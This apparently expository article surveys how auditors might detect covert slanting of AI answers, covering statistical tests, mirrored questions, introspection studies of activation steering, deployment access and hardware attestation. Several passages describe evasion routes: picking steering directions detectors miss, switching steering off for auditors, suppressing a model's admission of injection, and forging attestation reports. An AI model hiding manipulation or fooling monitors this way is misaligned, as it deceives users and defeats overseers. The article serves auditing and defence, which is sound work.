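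All ten kinds occur in public models. For each kind, the researchers gave five prompts to three models, and every model produced at least one example. They wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is.

To score a judge, the researchers needed answers they already knew to be manipulative or clean. They instructed two small open models to act on a hidden intention only on chosen topics, then collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered it. Simple classifiers trained on such answers often failed when the same behaviour appeared in a new context. Language models were better judges, but how well they did depended on how much help they were given. The table shows the percentage of manipulative answers that three OpenAI models caught, followed by the percentage of clean answers that they wrongly flagged.

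| Judge | Told which kind to look for | Given all ten definitions | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88 / 10 | 91 / 29 | 80 / 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 / 11 | 82 / 21 | 73 / 10 |
| o3 | 78 / 10 | 67 / 13 | 48 / 3 |

The newer GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1. Without a hint, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulative answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught 98 per cent of the manipulative answers but also flagged 66 per cent of the clean ones, the opposite problem to o3's.

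Even the best of these figures would be hard to use if slanted answers are rare. The share of flags that are correct depends on the prevalence π, which is the proportion of answers that really are manipulative:

correct flags / all flags = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

TPR is the share of manipulative answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of clean answers that it flags. If 1 per cent of 10,000 answers were manipulative, GPT-4.1 with a hint about what to look for would flag 88 of the 100 manipulative answers and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct, and without a hint the figure falls to about 4 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 clean answers while still catching as many manipulative ones.

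The prevalence of slanted answers depends partly on what the auditor asks. If a system slants most of its answers about one territorial dispute, an auditor who asks only about that dispute will find many slanted answers, and most of the flags will be correct. If half the answers were slanted, 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct. But the auditor must already suspect that dispute, and working out which topic to suspect is much of the problem.

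Srivastav and colleagues consider their test a best case, because the manipulation was overt and confined to one reply. Belief selection would be harder to catch, because the sentence "Popov invented radio" contains no flattery or pressure. If a small push has raised the claim from 50 to 62 per cent of answers, the slanted system is only 1.24 times as likely as the balanced one to answer "Popov". An auditor who began with even odds that the system was slanted would be about 55 per cent sure of it after reading one such answer. A more capable judge couldn't be any surer, because the answer contains no further evidence.

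Even with an imperfect judge, an auditor can detect that a system is slanting answers by counting flags. In the 1 per cent example, GPT-4.1 would flag 10.8 per cent of the system's answers, compared with 10 per cent of a clean system's. An auditor could detect that difference with about 24,000 answers from each system, assuming that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both. The auditor still wouldn't know which of the flagged answers were slanted.

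### How many answers it takes

A simple count needs far fewer answers when each one names a claim. Suppose an auditor has a reference model, a copy known to run without the suspected change, and it names Marconi and Popov equally often. In the product, a push of 0.5 on the log-odds has raised Popov to 62.2 per cent. The auditor puts the same question to both systems many times and compares the results. The number of answers needed from each system is approximately:

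n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two shares are p₁ and p₂. The value z_α depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm when the systems are identical, and z_β on how often the test should catch a real difference. By convention, researchers often accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of catching the difference (the power). This makes z_α 1.96 and z_β 0.84, so:

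n = 2.80² × (0.235 + 0.25) / 0.1225² ≈ 250

If the auditor tests 1,000 questions this way, about 50 will raise false alarms even if the two systems are identical. The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of questions. This raises z_α to 4.06 and n to about 775 for each question. The same formula gives these numbers for other tilts:

| Favoured claim's share, reference and product | Answers from each system, one question | Answers from each system per question, 1,000 questions |
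|---|---|---|
| 50% and 62.2% | 250 | 775 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 4,770 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 30,000 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,070 | 3,260 |

An auditor needs about four times as many answers to detect a tilt that is half as large. An operator can therefore hide a tilt by making it smaller, but only by giving up much of its effect.

An auditor who suspects that a product favours one side across many disputes can save effort by asking 250 different questions once each and counting how often the answers favour that side. Convovo found lopsided results similarly, by adding up answers about hundreds of elections. Pooling answers works badly if the operator has slanted only one of the 250, because one answer barely changes the total.

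These figures also assume that the answers are independent, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that every answer falls clearly on one side. Answers about radio often don't, because most models present the credit as disputed. The auditor would have to count "disputed" as a third outcome, and a fall in the share of "disputed" answers might be the first sign of a slant.

### Comparing longer answers

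For longer answers, an auditor needs a way to compare whole texts. In *Don’t Change My View*, Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett adapted a test that other researchers had developed to catch companies using a copied system prompt. It has four steps:

1. Put the same few questions to the model several times at two different dates, or to the model and a reference.
2. Use a second program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and average the lists for each batch.
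3. Measure how similar the two averages are. Then shuffle the answers to each question between the batches and measure again, many times over.
4. Report a change if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give averages as far apart as the real ones.

The shuffling shows how much two batches would differ by chance, which matters because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on system prompts that they had secretly biased. In some, they told the model that it was a Christian. In others, they told it to believe a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but not to mention the belief. The test questions were about general politics and didn't mention the theory. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones. It also detected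 a single edit to the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 in all 37 trials.

This is a good result for a method that needs no access to the model, but giving a model a whole religion or worldview is a much bigger change than tilting one claim from 50 to 62 per cent. The researchers tested only changes to system prompts. They also warn that harmless changes, even typing errors in a system prompt, can trigger the method. Somebody would still have to read the answers to see whether they had moved toward one side. The test would also raise about 18 false alarms a year for a system that never changed if it were used every day at the 5 per cent level.

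A bigger problem is that this design uses the first batch of answers as the reference, so the test detects change rather than slant. A product that had favoured Popov since its launch would pass every time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheaper test that requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the model gives. It would also miss a slant that was already there when tracking began, and it requires a provider that discloses those probabilities.

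### Mirrored questions

An auditor without a reference can ask a model matching questions about opposing sides and compare the answers. To check for hidden advertising, Camargo suggests asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, and seeing whether it keeps recommending the same one. Repeating this would distinguish a preference for a brand from a preference for whichever name comes first.

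In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for political bias by pairing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and gun rights, and asking models to argue for and against each. (This is a different team from Pham and colleagues, who planted the fictional biographies.) In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements. Neither answer looks strange by itself, and the researchers argue that this kind of bias shows up only when somebody compares many answers.

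The researchers used a language model to give two percentage scores. Sentiment Consistency is high if the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, and Helpfulness Consistency is high if the answers engage with the request. The second score is needed because a model could appear balanced by refusing everything. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for sentiment and 76 for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the commercial models tested, with 47 for sentiment and 88 for helpfulness. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat both sides alike, which raised its sentiment score from 21 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95.

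An auditor who looks only at the helpfulness score can miss a slant. The judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the results, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other can score the same as one that half-helps both. GPT-5.5 assigned the reported scores, including its own, although the researchers found that other leading models ranked the systems in the same order.

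A mirrored test assumes that the two subjects deserve the same treatment. This is reasonable for a request to write a slogan for each party, but fair answers about Obama and Reagan might differ because they did different things. The assumption is even weaker for competing factual claims. A model might name Marconi more often than Popov as the inventor of radio because of a hidden rule, or because more published work supports Marconi's claim. Mirrored questions can show that a model requires better evidence for one claim than for the other, but not how often it should assert each one.

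The low scores also make deliberate slanting harder to identify. If every leading model treats opposing subjects unequally, an asymmetry doesn't show whether somebody slanted the model deliberately or it learned the habit in training. A model can also pass one mirrored test and fail another. The six models that Pradhan and colleagues studied could all argue either side on request but still tilted their advice.

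### Knowing what to ask

Automation can help an auditor who doesn't know where a slant might be. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated biases in seven models' decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. A helper model read 30 applications for each task and listed details that might affect a decision. The software then produced two versions of each application, one that included or emphasised the detail and one that didn't, and recorded the tested model's decisions.

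In most pairs, both applications get the same decision, which gives no evidence of bias. The researchers used McNemar's test on the pairs with different decisions. If a detail has no effect, it should turn a rejection into an acceptance about as often as it does the reverse. They tested each guess on up to 2,500 applications and corrected for the number of guesses. To save money, they dropped unpromising guesses early and stopped testing once the evidence was strong, which cut the number of requests by about a third.

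In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants whose forms mentioned a minority religion at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher, although their finances were identical. The model's written reasoning cited religion in only about an eighth of the cases where the decision changed. The search also found biases that the earlier studies had not looked for, including one in favour of applicants who speak Spanish. Auditors can therefore find quite small effects without naming them in advance.

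The same approach could work for contested facts, with the helper model listing disputes and writing questions about each. It would miss any dispute the helper didn't list. An operator could exploit this by slanting only obscure subjects, but then few users would see the slanted answers. Variations in wording are harder to cover, because a rule might act only when a user phrases the question a certain way.

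Regularly recording a system's answers can help show whether and when it changed, as long as the answers come from the same product that people use. For example, MIT researchers ran a public dashboard, the LLM Election Observatory, that tracked in real time how popular chatbots answered questions about the 2026 midterm elections (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*).

### Testing the product that people use

Many audits don't test the chat product. Researchers usually send questions through an API, the interface that developers' programs use, because it is cheaper and easier to automate than a chat window. But the chat product may add its own system prompt, search tools, moderation and memory.

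In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT models through the API and the ordinary chat interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through each route, with another model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. OpenAI's documentation described the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models, but ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API. In the chat interface, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so an auditor couldn't apply a standard correction to API results.

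The API's behaviour also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier project found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from ChatGPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model in October, they found more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar margin. Each comparison rests on just 14 conversations per version, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the size of the differences is uncertain. Still, a reversal that large suggests that a test result can be out of date within weeks.

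A larger study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), found smaller average gaps. It compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests, sending identical questions to the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other, with memory off and web search disabled where possible. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent. Individual gaps could be much larger. For example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on one test of common-sense reasoning.

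Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the chat product. They added system prompts that people had published for the products, which made the API's answers less consistent, as in the chat window. But the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings did not significantly change accuracy. The published prompts may have been incomplete, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both interfaces ran exactly the same model.

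An auditor might choose a product's API version as a convenient reference model, and could then find a statistically convincing difference even though nobody had slanted the product. Wang and colleagues measured gaps in accuracy, so the gap on contested claims could be larger or smaller. The two versions may also use different sources. The Decoder reports that researchers in Hamburg compared more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to German-language news questions and found that the API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites than the web version did. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more cautiously than their APIs.

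Testing the product directly is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours to respect usage limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, collecting the 250 product answers for a single suspected claim would take five hours. Testing 1,000 claims, with 775 answers to each, would take about 21 months, during which the product would almost certainly change. Terms of service may also forbid automated questions. A provider that recognised an auditor's accounts could switch the slant off for them.

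### The Princeton audit

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) avoided some of these problems by testing ChatGPT through real users' accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five American states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions from their accounts about candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote.

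The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. The repeated answers with memory off showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory. Two AI judges from different companies, which were not told whether memory was on, scored every answer from -3 (favouring the Democrats) to 3 (favouring the Republicans).

Switching memory on changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation would, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP suggests that the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

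The results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change. According to a quotation from the first version of CITP's analysis, answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The version published nine days later reports no substantial differences in sources or tone. The evidence that memory shifts answers toward the user's party is only just significant (p < 0.05), and much weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001).

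The audit shows that repeated questions can reveal a shift of a tenth of a point, which no reader could notice in a single answer. Answers with memory off are an imperfect baseline, however, because ChatGPT may still have access to a user's name, approximate location and pattern of use. If those details also affect its answers, the study understates the total effect of personalisation. The comparison also cannot detect a slant that is the same with memory on and off.

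### Why answers don't reveal the cause

Suppose a careful audit of the real product finds that it names Popov in 62.2 per cent of answers, compared with 50 per cent for a trustworthy reference. The auditor has shown a tilt, but it could come from a logit rule, a system prompt, retrieved pages or fine-tuning. Camargo proves that two differently built systems can give exactly the same answers, and no number of questions will tell such systems apart.

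Let P(w) be the probability that the model itself gives to the next token w, and let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that an operator would like users to see. The operator adds this amount to each token's logit:

log [Q(w) / P(w)]

Under the earlier formula for logit steering, the served probability becomes:

P(w) · exp(log [Q(w) / P(w)]) = Q(w)

In the radio example, the operator adds 0.219 to Popov's logit and subtracts 0.281 from Marconi's, which changes their probabilities from 50 per cent each to 62.2 and 37.8 per cent. A second system with no such rule could have parameters that give 62.2 and 37.8 per cent directly. Both systems would then produce each answer with the same probability. An operator can apply the rule again at every token, so the argument extends from single words to whole answers. The argument requires only that Q gives no probability to a token that P rules out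 completely. The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities gives every token at least a tiny chance, so this condition excludes almost nothing.

In the proof's example, the auditor has already found the slant but cannot identify its source, so the proof does not show that slants are undetectable. It also does not show that either system would be easy to build. An exact match requires the second model to have the right probabilities for every possible prompt, and real fine-tuning tends to change other answers as well. The steering that Tam tested also affected unrelated subjects and produced invented quotations. Such side effects could make one explanation more likely than another, even if they can't prove which is correct.

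The formal result covers only a logit rule and a change of parameters. Camargo argues that prompts, retrieval and activation steering can also produce overlapping behaviour. This is plausible, but the equation doesn't prove that any of them could match an arbitrary set of probabilities exactly. The result also applies only to auditors who see nothing but the answers. An auditor with privileged access could settle the question.

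Auditors can still learn something about causes by changing the settings available to them. The Princeton researchers could attribute the shift they found to the memory setting because they compared answers given to the same user with it on and off. If a slant disappeared when the auditor switched off web search and changed nothing else, retrieval would be the likely cause. But the auditor couldn't tell from the answers whether the switch also changed something else, such as the system prompt. Many parts of a served system, including its fine-tuning and any hidden logit rule, have no switch that outsiders can use.

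## What access to the inside of the system would show

To get dependable evidence of whether someone is steering a model, an auditor needs access to the system's probabilities, parameters, activations or settings, or signed proof of what ran. Asking the model is not enough. Some models can tell that something has altered their activations, but none does so reliably enough to protect a user, and whoever steers a model can also control its answer.

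### Asking the model

Researchers usually test this with concept injection. They find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "bread", add it while the model processes a prompt, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In other trials they add nothing, to measure false alarms.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports such tests on Gemma3-27B, an open Google model. At one steering strength, the model detected 10.8 per cent of injections and raised no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activations that accompanies refusals. Detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. The ability seems to come from preference training, since the base model claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether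 or not there was one.

Detection fell and false alarms increased when the prompt only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections. A user with a vague suspicion would probably ask a similar question.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test harder by switching the steering off before asking the model about it. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, therefore had to rely on intermediate results stored from earlier in the conversation. When they simply asked, steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When they first gave the model a document explaining how it might detect such changes, the probability was 39.9 per cent with steering and 0.8 per cent without. But the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, so it does not help every model.

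Models detect injections much better after training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections and tested them on 121 concepts left out of the training. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of the injections and named the concept in 71.2 per cent, while the weakest detected only 43 per cent. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none. The training could also do serious damage. Gemma 2 9B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 83 to 13 per cent.

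A covert operator could still avoid such a detector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa express how detectable a push is as a ratio of signal to noise:

SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the strength of the push, v is its direction, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. A push is harder to detect when it is weak or when activations already vary a lot along its direction. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at strengths below 1, but more than 90 per cent at strength 2.

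The trained model also recognised only directions similar to those in its training. It detected 91 per cent of injections when the direction came from a simple classifier, but only 1 per cent when it came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variation in the data. An operator who knew how the detector was trained could choose a direction it would miss.

Learning to detect steering made models more susceptible to it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models toward particular wrong answers on 150 factual questions. Detection training raised the average steering success rate from 14 to 40 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and by 4 to 14 percentage points in the other four models. Strong steering had often made the untrained models incoherent, but the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Detection training could therefore remove the garbled text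 that might otherwise alert users.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether models detect steering at all. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done fairly well on the test without these trials, but they often classified the new trials as injections too. Even when given a third option for trials where the prompt was the cause, the models could not tell these trials from injections. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

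They also re-examined a study closer to belief selection, in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they favoured a remembered answer or a contradictory one in the prompt. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better, so the models' predictions may not show that they could observe the conflict between the two answers. The classifier predicted the strength of the remembered answer correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and about 33 per cent for guessing among the three possible levels.

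None of these experiments injected one of a model's own competing claims. A push toward "Popov" during a question about radio may be harder to notice than a push toward "bread" in an unrelated conversation, because the name is already relevant to the question.

A better detector would not solve the user's problem, because the deployer controls what the user reads. The deployer could add an instruction to deny steering, lower the logit of "yes", or switch the steering off whenever someone asks about it. Logit steering also leaves nothing unusual in the activations for the model to detect, because it acts after the last layer and affects later calculations only through the words already chosen. An answer of "yes" would not be reliable evidence of steering either, as Grok's contradictory explanations of the South Africa remarks showed.

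### What auditors can get

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) builds on their work by proposing three levels of access for outside evaluators. These are black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information.

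*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When companies grant more access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the first level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies less open about their models and data.

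An auditor looking for covert slanting may learn more from a system's deployment records than from the model's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as having the weights (the model's parameters), the training data and the training software. It defines grey-box access as having the logs, the system prompts in force, the retrieval store and the configuration, but not the weights. Because belief selection happens while the system runs, an auditor could miss it entirely with only the weights, but might find the instruction or steering file in an afternoon with only the deployment records.

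### Word probabilities

Some services report the probabilities of possible next tokens. If an auditor can get these from both the product and a reference model, a single request could reveal the tilt from 50 to 62.2 per cent that took about 250 answers from each system to find. Camargo suggests measuring the difference as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

δ = ½ · Σ_w |P_served(w) − P_ref(w)|

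For Marconi and Popov this is ½ × (0.122 + 0.122), or 12.2 percentage points.

The probabilities can also reveal the shape of a logit rule. Dividing each served probability by its reference value and taking logarithms gives:

log [P′(w) / P(w)] = λ · s(w) − log Z

Here λ · s(w) is the operator's push on token w, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The log-probabilities of tokens that the rule ignores all change by −log Z, so any token the operator favours stands out. In the two-name example, the changes for Popov and Marconi differ by 0.5, which is the push the operator added.

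Different parameters could still produce the same probabilities, but fine-tuning usually changes the probabilities of many tokens by different amounts. If only "Popov" had changed in probability relative to thousands of other tokens, a logit rule would be the more likely explanation.

Many commercial services return only text, as Camargo points out. A dishonest provider could also report the probabilities from before it applied its rule. The choice between claims may be spread over several words, in which case the auditor has to multiply the probabilities of the words in each possible sentence.

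### The weights

An auditor who has the weights can run the model without the deployer's system prompt, retrieval or steering and measure how evenly it is balanced between Marconi and Popov. If it favours Popov as much as the product does, the slant probably came from training. If it favours Popov less, something in the deployment is the likely cause, though this test can't identify which part.

The answers may also change without anyone intending a slant. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells verifiable access to models, points out that a provider may be running a compressed version of the model or letting it read less of the conversation, either of which could change the answers.

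An auditor can go further by replaying an actual answer. This requires the weights, the complete text that the model received, and the seed, a number that determines the sampler's random choices. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks Popov if it is below Popov's probability. Without steering the cutoff is 0.5, and with steering it is 0.622. A replay therefore gives a different name only when the number falls between the two, which happens 12.2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mismatch in 23 replays is:

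1 − (1 − 0.122)²³ ≈ 0.95

One mismatch might come from rounding differences between machines, but repeated mismatches toward the same claim would be hard to explain that way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that replay works well for anyone who has the weights, text and seed, but customers of a closed model never have all three.

### Live activations

If the auditor also has activations recorded while the product was answering, they can calculate each layer's output from the layer below and compare it with the recording. In an unsteered model, the two should match apart from rounding. Activation steering would leave a difference of m·d at the steered layer, which would reveal the steering's strength and direction even if the answer looked normal. A rule that acts only on certain subjects would show up only if the recordings included answers about those subjects.

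Recorded activations can also contradict what the model writes. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to their steered model, the probability of "yes, there was an injection" came close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62. The last two or three of the 64 layers then suppressed it, and the model's most likely answer to the plain question was "no".

This method misses a logit rule, which acts after the activations. It also misses a constant push that the deployer has saved into the model, because adding the same m·d at every position is equivalent to adding a constant to that layer's parameters. If the auditor recalculates the layers from the altered file, everything matches. Only a comparison with the original file would reveal the change.

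Outsiders cannot buy this kind of access. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documented services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered activation monitoring through its API.

### Serving code, settings and change logs

The settings are often the most direct evidence. For example, the settings file for IBM's vLLM add-on would show whether steering was in use. To learn which way the steering slanted the answers, the auditor would have to ask the system the same questions with steering on and off, keeping the seed and everything else fixed. Any consistent difference must then come from the steering.

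An auditor who reads the code may still miss a rule that depends on facts about the user, or one that calls another program to score each word. The company might also show the auditor code that it doesn't run, or change the settings after the auditor leaves.

Camargo proposes that companies sign every policy change and record it in a log that reveals tampering. Such a log might have shown who made the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. But it would record only changes made through the official process, and someone who could bypass review might also bypass the log. A slant present since launch would also never appear as a change.

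### How attestation works

Attestation is meant to close the gap between the settings a company shows and the ones it runs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the basic procedure, and Tinfoil has a working version for language models. In outline:

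1. The operator publishes the expected hash of the program and its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If the source code is public, outsiders can build the program themselves and check that they get the same hash.
2. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the code and settings that the operator has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
3. A user's software or an auditor sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
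4. The user's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the published hash.
5. It also checks that the report covers the encryption key for the current connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that without this step the report might describe a different connection.

The weights need an extra step because the server loads them after the measurement. Tinfoil divides the weight file into four-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, and combines the hashes into a single root hash. It includes the root hash in the settings the hardware measures. The operating system then checks every block it reads against that hash and returns an error if one does not match.

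Camargo would have the hardware sign the inference policy as well:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Sign_K is a signature made with the key K, H means "hash of", and t is the time. The four hashes cover the weights θ, the policy I, the sampler settings S and the serving code C. Camargo's proposed deployment manifest, a list of everything that shapes the answers, adds the system prompt, the retrieval system and any activation steering.

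A deployer might publish a manifest without a logit rule, then add one that favours Popov. If the rule is in the measured code or settings, the measurement will no longer match the published hash, and users' software will not connect. The deployer could fix this by publishing a new hash, but then everyone would know that something had changed, and auditors could ask to see the change.

A careful deployer would instead try to keep the rule out of the measurement. IBM's add-on can accept a different steering direction with each request, so its code would have the same hash whichever direction it used. The measured program therefore has to reject steering instructions that are not in the manifest, much as Tinfoil's system rejects the wrong weights. A deployer could also alter the question before it reaches the protected program, or the answer after it leaves. A direct encrypted connection between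 the user's device and that program prevents both, but a web page served by the same deployer could still change what the user sees.

Even perfect attestation proves only which policy ran. A rule that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "Popov" would pass every check if the manifest included it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* similarly notes that attestation establishes the identity of code but not that it is harmless, so somebody has to audit the source. Camargo likewise leaves people and institutions to judge whether a policy is neutral or acceptable.

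### Systems in use and what they cost

Tinfoil's system works with open models, where anyone can download the published weights and calculate the same root hash. Customers can also use it with private weights, in which case their users can check that the model has not changed but cannot see what is in it. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, a manifest lists the software and the model, and the company publishes the expected measurements in a public log.

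Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a much larger system, which runs some Apple Intelligence features on Google's servers. Apple promises to publish all the binaries (the finished programs) for inspection and to give security researchers access to live machines. Apple devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. For the most sensitive components, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to defeat it. Apple (2026) also released an Ernst & Young report, covering May 2025 to April 2026, on its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute.

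Apple built all this to protect users' data, and it does not promise in its announcement to explain how the models treat disputed subjects. Apple's requirement that an attacker should not be able to target particular users could still help with covert slanting, because it would make it harder for an outsider to give one person a different version of the software.

Ansari found that, as of September 2026, none of four large API providers offered attested inference, though the hardware existed. Ansari expected integration to take about two to three years. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but the signatures don't certify the whole process behind an answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts for API requests and answers. These would be easier to introduce than attested inference, but they would not prove that the provider had used no hidden prompt, retrieval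 or policy.

Lost speed is probably not the main obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without hardware protection. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1 to 3 per cent and poorly configured ones by 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not measure how much attestation slows a system. Tinfoil reports that checking the weights makes a model take about 80 per cent longer to load but has no effect once the model is in memory.

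### Forged attestations

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can forge the evidence. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered a signing key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security status, which let them produce valid-looking reports for unprotected programs. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and made an unprotected user interface for a language model pass its checks.

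Intel told the researchers that a software update cannot fix the underlying problem in current processors, and the chip makers do not count physical attacks among the threats their products protect against. This is a serious weakness here because a provider that owns its data centre has physical access to the machines. Hosting the model with an independent cloud company would help, unless that company colluded with the provider. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now let users verify that a machine is in a secure location.

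Forgery would at least require deliberate, technically skilled fraud, which is harder than quietly editing a settings file. An insider without access to the building would find forgery much harder. More broadly, Ansari judges that current verification methods work against cooperative deployers but that none is adequate against a highly capable state.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

Cryptography might remove the need to trust chip makers. In Song's system, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The commitment keeps these secret but prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then supplies a mathematical proof that an answer came from a calculation consistent with what it committed to. Checking every step would take too long, so the proof covers a random sample of steps.

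The sampling can miss the kind of small change that covert belief selection might use. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song says that the system does not protect against small changes to the output or the sampling. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a 200-token answer could contain up to 19 altered tokens, far more than it takes to replace "Marconi" with "Popov".

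The proofs are also slow to produce. One for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, although checking proofs takes only milliseconds. Ansari estimates that cryptographic proofs for the largest models are five to ten years away. Song's method seems better suited to catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because that substitution changes most of the calculation.

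### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a system prompt or scoring rule may contain methods a competitor would want. Hashes and commitments let a company prove that it is still using the same secret policy, but they work equally well if that policy is slanted, so someone independent has to read it at least once.

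Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest that some members of an audit team could inspect sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

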